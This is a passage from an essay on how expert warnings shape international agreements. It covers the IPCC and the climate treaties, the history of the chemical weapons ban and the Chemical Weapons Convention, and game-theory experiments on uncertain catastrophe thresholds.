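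The authors then write a draft and send it to outside experts. They revise it and send it out again, this time to governments as well. For the 1995 report on the effects of climate change, 700 experts from 58 countries commented in the first round. The authors mostly decide for themselves how to respond to the comments.

Finally, the authors condense each report into a summary for policymakers, and government delegates go through it line by line until nobody objects. The full report does not need line-by-line approval. Small island states push for stronger language about the danger, while oil producers want more emphasis on uncertainty and on gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries want the summary to stress past emissions, which came mostly from rich countries, while rich countries prefer to stress future emissions. A British diplomat remembered the 1990 session in Sundsvall,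 Sweden, ending at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates crowded around the podium shouting at each other.

Governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence that their own delegates have approved. In 1995 the delegates to the IPCC accepted that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. Wirth, by then the chief American climate negotiator, used the finding to argue that the scientific debate was over and that states should commit to binding limits. The panel also drew in countries that had taken little interest before. By Agrawala's count, the number of participating countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first plenary in 1988 to 98 in 1995. The IPCC spent almost half of its annual budget on bringing experts from developing countries to meetings.

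Governments have sometimes stopped the authors from passing off a value judgment as a finding. Economists working on the 1995 report valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and one in developing countries at $150,000 to estimate the cost of climate damage. The plenary refused to approve the report that July. Agrawala thinks this might have been avoided if somebody had made the authors respond properly to reviewers' criticisms.

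The IPCC's procedures take time. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who chaired the treaty talks, complained publicly that the panel had helped create a convention and now could not supply the science the convention needed on schedule. The panel responded with short technical papers that reused text governments had already approved. Each took about six months. Full assessments have become slower as the rules have grown more detailed, and the sixth ran from 2015 to 2023.

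Consensus also makes the conclusions vaguer. One or two governments can delay or weaken a summary, and Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve it instead. Lobbyists also learned to use the review stage. American industry groups submitted identical comments as individual experts, as private organisations and through the official US government review, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was. Even so, Agrawala considers the IPCC's cautious statements easier to defend scientifically than the thresholds proposed in 1987.

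Grundmann raises a different objection, that an institution built to find consensus encourages politicians to think they must wait until scientists agree, and that opponents of action then only have to show that some uncertainty remains. The American spray-can ban did not depend on such agreement.

### The framework convention and the Paris Agreement

The scientific summary of the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, warned that without controls, temperatures would rise faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Tolba hoped to prepare a treaty through a small group of specialists, as he had for ozone. Brazil and Mexico distrusted this plan because few developing countries had contributed to the report and because they saw climate policy as inseparable from economic development. They got the UN General Assembly to take over the talks. Negotiators first met in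 February 1991, and the treaty was ready for the Rio summit in June 1992.

Members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change promise to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the treaty does not define how much warming is dangerous. They must report their emissions, using methods the IPCC helped develop. Industrialised members also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States would not accept this as a binding target.

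The Toronto statement had called for almost exactly this kind of treaty, a framework convention to be followed by specific protocols. Its main elements were to be ready for an intergovernmental conference in 1992. But the similarity is weak evidence that Toronto shaped the result, because UNEP had called for a climate convention in 1985 and the ozone treaties already provided the model. Toronto's own contribution, the 20 percent cut, does not appear in the convention.

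The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries. In December 2015 governments adopted a looser design in the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Each member writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The agreement's legal obligations are mainly procedural. Members must submit pledges and report on their progress, but they are not obliged to meet their targets, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. On the outcome scale, the agreement is a binding treaty with checks on reporting but hardly any on emissions cuts.

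The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave these duties more force on 23 July 2025. Law students from Pacific islands had campaigned for a ruling, Vanuatu's government took up the idea, and the General Assembly put the question to the court in 2023. In a unanimous advisory opinion, the judges found that states have limited freedom in setting their pledges. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal, which the judges took to be 1.5°C. States must also make serious efforts to fulfil their pledges.

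The court found a second source of obligation in customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty. These rules require every state to take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A government that fails to take such care, for instance by subsidising or licensing fossil fuels, may be breaking international law and could owe compensation if others can prove it caused their losses.

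Advisory opinions are not binding, so the court cannot order anyone to close a coal mine. But lawyers can cite this opinion in national courts, and a negotiator can no longer easily claim that the size of a pledge is purely a domestic matter. The judges relied on the IPCC's reports, which the states that took part in the case accepted as the best available science.

### Emissions and projected warming

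Almost every country has joined the framework convention, and the IPCC had 195 member states in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Few international agreements have such wide membership, but the effect on emissions has been much more limited.

UNEP compares emissions with the Paris goals in an annual report. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the October 2026 edition, puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about the same as in 2024, and the uncertainty is too large to tell whether emissions have peaked. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016. UNEP's own summary, reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says that 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion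 tonnes over the past decade, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if governments carried out all their pledges. Both figures are well above the Paris goals, but when governments adopted the agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the American withdrawal in January 2026 would cancel about 0.1°C of recent progress.

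UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with helping to lower warming projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). UNEP helped found the IPCC, so it is not a neutral judge. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the treaty caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and cheap solar panels would have replaced some coal without an agreement. Still, national targets and subsidies helped create the market that made the panels cheap, and some governments adopted those policies to fulfil their pledges.

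The 2026 report concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, the limit the court had endorsed fifteen months earlier. On the best path UNEP still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the present rate, and nobody knows whether they could.

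### Did the panel delay action?

*Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, one of the U.N. report's authors, as saying, "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions". Critics think the IPCC was part of the postponement. The White House accepted the panel partly to buy time, and work on a treaty probably could have started without another assessment. Agrawala thinks the evidence on climate change in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments adopted the Vienna Convention that year. Grundmann considers the IPCC remarkably ineffective politically and argues that outspoken scientists such as Sherwood Rowland achieved more for the ozone layer than an official panel has for the climate.

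Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations on the framework convention, took the opposite view. He told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have concluded it without the IPCC. Ripert was not a neutral judge, since he had led one of the panel's committees. He said that officials who had attended its meetings understood the problem and were more willing to negotiate, and that its working group on policy had already drafted possible elements of a treaty. In 1985 Tolba had the science but few governments behind him, and climate lacked the group of influential governments that had favoured a treaty on ozone.

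The panel may have delayed a climate treaty by about six years. It finished its first assessment less than two years after its first meeting, and governments signed the convention less than two years later. If Tolba had got his treaty in 1986, it would probably have set no limits, like the Vienna Convention. The panel's creation cannot be the reason for the delay in the decades since 1992, when governments had the scientific findings they had asked for but still disagreed about who should pay to replace fossil fuels.

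Grundmann's comparison with ozone is also unfair to the IPCC. No scientist, however outspoken, could have offered coal and oil producers in 1988 profitable substitutes like the ones DuPont hoped to sell. The panel did not make emissions cuts cheaper, but it gave governments a common account of the danger, which they probably needed before nearly all of them would join a treaty.

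## How a stigma becomes an inspected ban: chemical weapons

Governments first banned poison gas in 1899, before any army had gas shells. They banned its use again in 1925, and in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention they agreed to destroy their stocks and let inspectors into their chemical factories. The convention reached the highest outcome level, but unlike the climate treaties, it did not begin with a warning from scientists. Many chemists had once fought the ban.

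Richard Price rejects the obvious explanation for the ban, that gas is crueller than other weapons, in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) and in a book published two years later. A genealogy, in the sense he takes from Nietzsche, traces how a moral rule came about, including the accidents, without assuming that people adopted the rule for the reasons they now give.

Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, points out that soldiers of the First World War disagreed about gas. Wilfred Owen wrote a famous poem about a man choking on it, but the soldiers in *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks more horrifying. Many troops grudgingly accepted gas as they got used to it and to the defences against it. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been injured by gas, later recommended it as more humane than conventional weapons.

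### A ban on a weapon nobody had

For centuries, Europeans had considered poison a dishonourable weapon. A 1675 treaty between France and the Holy Roman Empire banned poisoned bullets, and in 1874 a conference in Brussels drafted a wider rule against poison, but governments never ratified it. When delegates met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the laws of war, they banned poison with hardly any discussion. Price cites a legal study suggesting that the rule began with medieval kings, who were likely to be the victims.

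The delegates dealt with gas separately, in a group discussing explosives. They produced a declaration against projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and 27 countries signed it, according to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*. Russia had called the conference to limit armaments, but the conference failed to do so. Price thinks the delegates wanted to agree on something, and that a ban on a weapon nobody had was easy to accept.

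The American delegation refused to sign. Its naval expert, Alfred Mahan, argued that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. But a member of the American commission reported that others were inclined to "attach odium" to the American position. Jurkovich tests for norms by how others react, and this reaction was a faint sign of one.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* explains that the attack did not breach the wording of the 1899 declaration because the troops fired no projectiles. Fritz Haber, the chemist who had worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, had proposed the attack and supervised it. He maintained that gas was no crueller than flying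 metal, and the German government made a similar defence.

Every major power then used gas. The French at first forbade shells filled with phosgene, a more lethal gas, and allowed them only when their position at Verdun looked critical in February 1916. The head of their chemical service later said they had waited until the Germans broke the letter of the declaration. By common estimates, gas injured about a million people in the war and killed some 90,000, roughly 1% of the soldiers who died.

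The 1899 declaration failed to prevent gas warfare, but Price argues that it made people judge gas differently. They condemned other weapons when armies used them against civilians or the wounded, but gas caused a scandal even when both sides used it against soldiers.

### The Geneva Protocol

After the war, the people who wanted to keep gas did much to make the public fear it. American and British manufacturers wanted tariffs against foreign chemicals, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive budget cuts, so both exaggerated how terrible the next gas war would be. In March 1921, a *New York Times* headline based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service said that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that without this campaign gas might not have returned to the diplomatic agenda at all.

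The question of banning gas came up again at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts advised the five main naval powers that nobody could supervise research on gas, and that factories made several war gases for peaceful purposes. It thought governments could ban gas attacks on cities, as they might ban attacks with high explosives, but should allow the use of gas against troops. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode this advice and proposed a complete ban on use. His colleague Elihu Root wrote the text, which declared that the civilised world had already "justly condemned" gas. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought the ban neither new nor important. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines.

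Scientists had little more influence at the League of Nations, which the United States had not joined. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how the British politician Lord Robert Cecil wanted to ask the world's scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas. He hoped that armies could not use it once everyone knew how it worked. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew no way to persuade scientists to do this. A smaller committee then consulted chemists and bacteriologists, eight of whom answered. Its 1924 report concluded that nobody had yet found a way to protect civilians, and that a country with a large chemical industry could secretly prepare an attack on its neighbours. The League never officially released the report.

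The ban came out of a conference on the arms trade that met in Geneva in May 1925. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed to forbid exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas, while their neighbours could go on making it. The Italian general Alberto de Marinis argued that states had to renounce the use of gas before they could stop the trade in it. The conference's lawyers could not agree on whether using gas was already illegal.

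Delegates were ready to leave the question to a later conference, but Switzerland wanted them to act at once, and Burton suggested reusing Root's text from Washington. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland persuaded them to include bacteriological warfare. They signed the result, barely a page long, on 17 June.

The origin of the rule is clear in this case, because Root's wording can be traced from Washington to Geneva. Root, a lawyer and former minister, had set aside the experts' conclusions. His claim that the world had already condemned gas was doubtful, since the lawyers in Geneva could not confirm it, but each new text cited the earlier ones as proof. Price and Tannenwald think the interwar bans would probably have failed without the 1899 declaration to refer back to.

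The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, so its members could keep making and storing it. The conference that produced the protocol had no mandate to disarm anyone, and its participants did not know how to forbid the manufacture of chemicals that were also used to make dyes and medicines. Many members also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that these declarations generally reduced the protocol to a ban on first use among its members. The protocol also had no means of verification.

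### The chemists who opposed the ban

Seven weeks after the signing, experts issued a warning against the ban itself. The American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, passed a resolution calling it "a menace to humanity" and to the safety of the United States, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). Its members argued that giving up gas meant going back to older and bloodier ways of killing.

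The chemists had powerful allies. *U.S. Ratification Failure* lists General Amos Fries, who headed the Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and several veterans' groups. EBSCO's history of the protocol notes that opponents often quoted a statistic that 25 percent of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 percent of gas casualties. The comparison was relevant to whether gas was uniquely cruel, but it left out lasting injuries. Masks had also helped to keep gas deaths down, so the statistic had little bearing on what gas might do to a city whose people had none.

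The Senate debated the protocol for one day in 1926 before its supporters withdrew it to avoid defeat. That December the Society's president blamed public opposition to gas on hysteria and propaganda, much of which had come from the gas lobby.

The United States did not join the protocol until 1975. Alan Nixon (1973), then the Society's president, told the Senate in a letter that the chemists had reversed their position in September 1970, after President Nixon asked senators to ratify. In 1973 they supported ratification without the exception President Nixon wanted, which would have kept the right to use tear gas and herbicides in war. It is hard to say how much of the delay the chemists caused, since the army's gas service and the veterans were lobbying for the same result. The chemists did not stop the protocol from entering into force elsewhere in 1928.

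### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. It argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Japan used gas in China. Germany, Britain and the United States did not use gas on the battlefield against one another, and the Americans did not use it against Japan, although many people had expected a general gas war to follow the attacks in Ethiopia and China.

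According to Price and Tannenwald, historians usually give three reasons why armies largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War. Each side threatened to retaliate, leaders and the public detested gas, and the armies were not ready to fight with it. The threat of retaliation is the most convincing reason in Europe. Germany had developed nerve agents, which kill in much smaller doses than the older gases, and the Allies had none. But in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too.

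Price and Tannenwald reply that fear of retaliation does not explain why leaders treated using gas as a special threshold. Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities with incendiaries despite the certainty of reprisals. In the Pacific, the American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese troops in caves, and Japan had little ability to retaliate. President Roosevelt, who detested gas, had promised not to use it first.

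The Pacific case is less clear than they suggest. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American gas attacks on Japan might have led to German ones in Europe, and the war with Japan ended only three months later. Price himself asks whether President Truman would still have refrained from using gas if the island fighting had gone on for another year or two.

The armies' lack of preparation was partly a result of the ban. Price cites a German account in which legal restraints helped keep gas a low priority for money and materials. Officers who doubted they would get permission to use gas had less reason to plan around it. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to military organisations' established ways of fighting, which did not include gas.

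The restraint became an argument against using gas, even among people who did not know the reasons for it. When American senators discussed Iraq's use of gas decades later, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used it in battle, though he had murdered people with it in the camps.

### Was gas simply not much use?

The main rival to Price's account, held by some scholars, is that governments banned gas because they could do without it. Gas depends on the wind, it is awkward to store and move, and masks and suits protect against it better than anything protects against high explosives. Realists explain the ban on landmines in the same way.

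Price answers that armies have never agreed that gas was useless. Most new weapons have drawbacks at first, and soldiers improve them and learn where they work. The stigma interrupted this process for gas. American officials in the 1920s also thought they were giving up "a material advantage" by supporting a ban, because the country's chemical industry was so large.

Low military value probably made the ban easier to keep, particularly for rich countries that later had precise bombs and nuclear weapons. But it does not explain the first ban well, because in 1899 nobody knew what gas could do. Price's account, in turn, relies so much on accidents that it offers little help in predicting which weapon will acquire a stigma next.

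### From Iraq to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988. The gas worked well against the many Iranian soldiers who had poor protection. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people, mostly civilians. The Geneva Protocol could not stop these attacks, but it gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for sending investigators.

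Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war. Its leaders then said they supported the general rule but had a right to defend their territory. Price and Tannenwald see this as evidence that the taboo had grown stronger, because Iraq, unlike Germany in 1915, did not openly argue that gas was acceptable. Finnemore and Sikkink would also count such justifications as a sign of a norm. But other governments did little to punish Iraq, and the Reagan administration largely played down the attacks, so by Jurkovich's test the norm was weaker than Iraq's excuses suggest.

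Governments had been negotiating a wider ban in Geneva since before the war. The attacks, and the discovery that Iraq had bought many of its chemicals and much of its equipment from Western companies, made a ban more urgent. In 1987 the Soviet Union, which had long resisted foreign inspectors, accepted mandatory short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

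This time scientists and companies helped to make the ban workable. From the 1970s Pugwash held workshops on chemical weapons that brought diplomats together with specialists such as Matthew Meselson and the British chemist Julian Perry Robinson. In September 1989 manufacturers from many countries met government officials in Canberra and promised to support a ban. Companies opened plants for trial inspections, where officials could see what inspectors needed to check and what firms needed to hide from competitors. The American industry's trade association, whose members would have faced trade restrictions if the United States stayed out, also urged the Senate to ratify the convention, which it did in 1997.

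### A definition by purpose

The experts in Washington were right in 1922 that a ban on particular gases would interfere with ordinary industry. Chlorine disinfects water, and manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics. The convention avoids this problem by defining chemical weapons according to their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Zanders traces this idea, called the general purpose criterion, to League committees that took up questions left unresolved in 1925.

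Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Novichok nerve agents, for instance, were illegal as weapons from the start, although governments did not add them to the treaty's lists until much later.

Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for, but they can measure how much of it a plant makes and compare that with how much the plant sells. The convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what members must declare and where inspectors should look.

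| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | A member may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Members declare plants above set amounts; inspectors visit the larger ones |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | Members declare plants that make over 30 tonnes a year; inspectors may visit those above 200 |
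| Other organic chemicals | Many unlisted compounds | Much of the chemical industry | Members declare plants that make over 200 tonnes a year; inspectors visit a selection |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that its designers modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. The OPCW's members elect an Executive Council of 41 states to oversee it. In a routine inspection, a team checks that a plant matches its declaration and looks for signs of listed chemicals that should not be there.

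Routine visits would miss a secret factory, so any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The host may cover equipment or lock away papers unrelated to the accusation, which is called managed access. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared looking foolish if the inspectors found nothing, or receiving a challenge in return. It is therefore uncertain how well the system would work against a determined cheat.

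The Biological Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose but has no inspectors, so the definition alone did not make inspection possible. Quantity also mattered, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and the factories and ingredients are hard to hide. An army can grow germs, however, from a small sample shortly before using them.

### Destroying the stockpiles

Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Both missed the original deadline of 2007 by years, mainly because burning or neutralising old nerve agent safely is slow and expensive. Russia finished in 2017. Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023.

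The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of 72,304 tonnes. According to VOA, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The convention had 193 members by then. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) lists the four countries outside it as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

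The total covers only what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stocks, but it had hidden others. In August 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The total also excludes weapons that armies abandoned long ago. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports China's complaint that Japan has missed its deadlines for destroying the gas weapons its army left in China.

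## Why states keep or refuse a costly agreement

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up a weapon they never expected to use. Governments find it harder to give up something they value, such as cheap energy or a lead in technology. In rationalist theories of international relations, a government joins and keeps an agreement if it expects to do better inside it than outside. On this view, an expert declaration matters only if it changes what governments expect, for instance by convincing them that a danger is larger than they thought or that other governments will also hold back.

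Finnemore and Sikkink would object that leaders also want esteem. A rationalist can count a bad reputation as a loss, but a theory that can count anything as a loss predicts very little. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Sunstein accepts that rationalist models cannot explain a decision until someone specifies what the decision-makers care about. The simplest of these models counts only material gains and losses.

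### Ten states and a shared danger

Suppose ten states can each restrain themselves, for instance by cutting emissions, at a cost of 5. Each state's restraint yields a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each receives 10, pays 5 and ends up 5 better off. But a state gets back only 1 of the 5 it pays, so restraining itself leaves it 4 worse off, whatever the others do. If the other nine restrain themselves and it does not, it gains 9 instead of 5. All ten governments can work this out, so none restrains itself and none gains anything. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and they call it free riding when a state benefits from the others' restraint without contributing.

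The dilemma becomes a coordination game if every state will suffer a catastrophic loss of 20 unless all ten restrain themselves, and everyone knows this. Each state then wants to restrain itself provided that the others do. If nine have joined, the tenth gives up 5, gains 1 and avoids the loss of 20, so joining leaves it 16 better off. None of the ten has a reason to leave afterwards, because its departure would bring on the catastrophe. The agreement can still fail, because a state that expects even one other to stay out would give up 5 by joining, gain only 1 and suffer the catastrophe anyway.

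The incentive to join disappears again if nobody knows how many states must hold back to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Each state that joins then lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 to that state when the loss is 20. Whether it is the first to join or the tenth, a state gives up 5 and gains 1 plus 2, a net loss of 2. No state joins, so the catastrophe is certain.

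A larger loss, L, restores the incentive. Joining pays if

1 + L/10 − 5 > 0, which means L > 40.

With a loss of 50, for instance, each state gains 1 by joining, whatever the others do. Experts who warn of an enormous danger could therefore change what governments do even if they cannot tell them how much restraint is enough. But a government that doubts the warning gives the loss less weight. If it thinks the warning has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the loss has to exceed 400 for joining to be worthwhile. The other governments also have to be convinced, because if only five believe the warning and hold back, the catastrophe still has an even chance of happening.

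Better knowledge of the threshold can have the same effect as a larger loss. If experts established that at least seven states had to hold back, the threshold could only be seven, eight, nine or ten. Once nine states had joined, the tenth would remove a one-in-four chance of losing 20 by joining. Removing that risk is worth 5 to it, so joining would bring a net gain of 1.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

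In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, divided into forty groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, so even a cheap chip returned only half its price to the buyer. In the basic version, every member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, which meant buying some expensive ones. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not mention the climate.

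Twenty groups knew the threshold, but ten of them did not know the exact size of the loss, which a spinning wheel would later set between €10 and €20. Eighteen of the twenty groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

For the other twenty groups, the wheel would set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups bought so few that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all of them lost. On average, players in the twenty groups had proposed targets of about 167 chips, higher than in the groups that knew the threshold, but their groups bought fewer than 80. Roughly four in five of the players broke their pledges.

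Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments endorsed a 2°C limit on global warming but pledged too little to meet it. Uncertainty about where the threshold lay ruined the students' cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference to it.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a second article, calculates how much uncertainty cooperation can withstand. Cooperation should survive if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than X/(c − b), where X is the loss, c is the cost of one more unit of restraint and b is the part of that unit's benefit that returns to whoever provides it. In the ten-state example, a loss of 40 divided by a net cost of 4 gives 10, the number of possible thresholds. In the laboratory, the loss was €15, an expensive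 chip cost €1 and its buyer got €0.05 back, so the limit was 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The results come from 500 students in groups of ten, with ten groups for each range.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
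| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None (one group had a 7% chance) | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the two articles probably share those groups. Cooperation collapsed between a range of ten chips and a range of twenty, as the formula predicted. Researchers who study a danger could therefore narrow their estimates for years without affecting what governments do, and then have a large effect with one more improvement.

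Students who play once for a few euros are a poor model of governments, which negotiate for decades and can punish one another. The players were also equally rich and knew the exact range of possible thresholds, which experts on a new danger seldom know. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later article on such experiments, cites evidence that groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage is gradual.

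Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when states know the threshold for a catastrophe, they will keep a treaty without further enforcement, because breaking it would bring the catastrophe on. Otherwise, governments have to punish violations or reward compliance.

### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol on ozone did this, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate mostly did not. The United States hardly needed an incentive on ozone. In 1987 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs, even if industry's estimate of the cost was right. The council and the Environmental Protection Agency both concluded that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by making the cuts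 alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. In the ten-state example, it would be a state that gains more than 5 from its own restraint.

Other countries had more reason to free ride. DuPont warned that manufacturers might move to non-member countries and keep making CFCs for export. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members prevented this. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the restrictions as another way to create a coordination game. If exclusion from the members' market costs a country more than it would save by staying out, it wants to join as long as it expects most others to join. Among the ten states, a trade penalty of more than 4 would be enough.

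Substitutes lowered the cost of restraint even though they were expensive, because refrigerant makes up little of a refrigerator's price. Some manufacturers also found they could do without such chemicals altogether.

Poorer countries still objected to paying for a problem that richer ones had caused. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay to comply with the protocol, and China and India joined within about two years. Governments refill the fund every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount until then, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. A UNEP meeting report (2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029.

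The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 lacked these advantages or had them to a lesser degree. Its limits did not apply to China or India, and it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. There was no cheap replacement for coal and oil. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

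Influential American analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, even if every member complied. Sunstein does not endorse their figures, but he thinks officials of both parties broadly believed them. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the U.S. economy or leave developing countries without commitments. It had approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously nine years earlier. A general American attitude to international law therefore cannot explain why the country accepted one treaty and refused the other.

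European governments also followed their interests. Britain, where a large chemical company exported CFCs, resisted controls on them but favoured limits on greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts against 1990 levels, which suited Britain because its power stations were already switching from coal to gas. It suited Germany too, since many East German factories had closed after reunification.

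Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how many more kinds of measures climate change requires. This weakens any simple lesson about treaty design. If Kyoto had copied Montreal's trade restrictions, members would have had trouble deciding which goods to restrict, because almost everything a country exports takes energy to make. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from trade restrictions, substitutes and payments all at once, so comparing it with Kyoto cannot show which mattered most.

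Scientists still matter in Sunstein's account, because the economists' estimate of skin cancer deaths depended on the chemists' work. Scientists also help to check what members report. IISD reports that in November 2025 members discussed gaps between the emissions countries report and those monitoring stations detect in the air.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Most states keep most of their treaties, and some scholars conclude from this that penalties hardly matter. Others reply that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they already planned to do, and that penalties matter when a treaty demands a real sacrifice.

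Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of the statistical evidence on the effects of treaties in 2022. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that they searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured these effects. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

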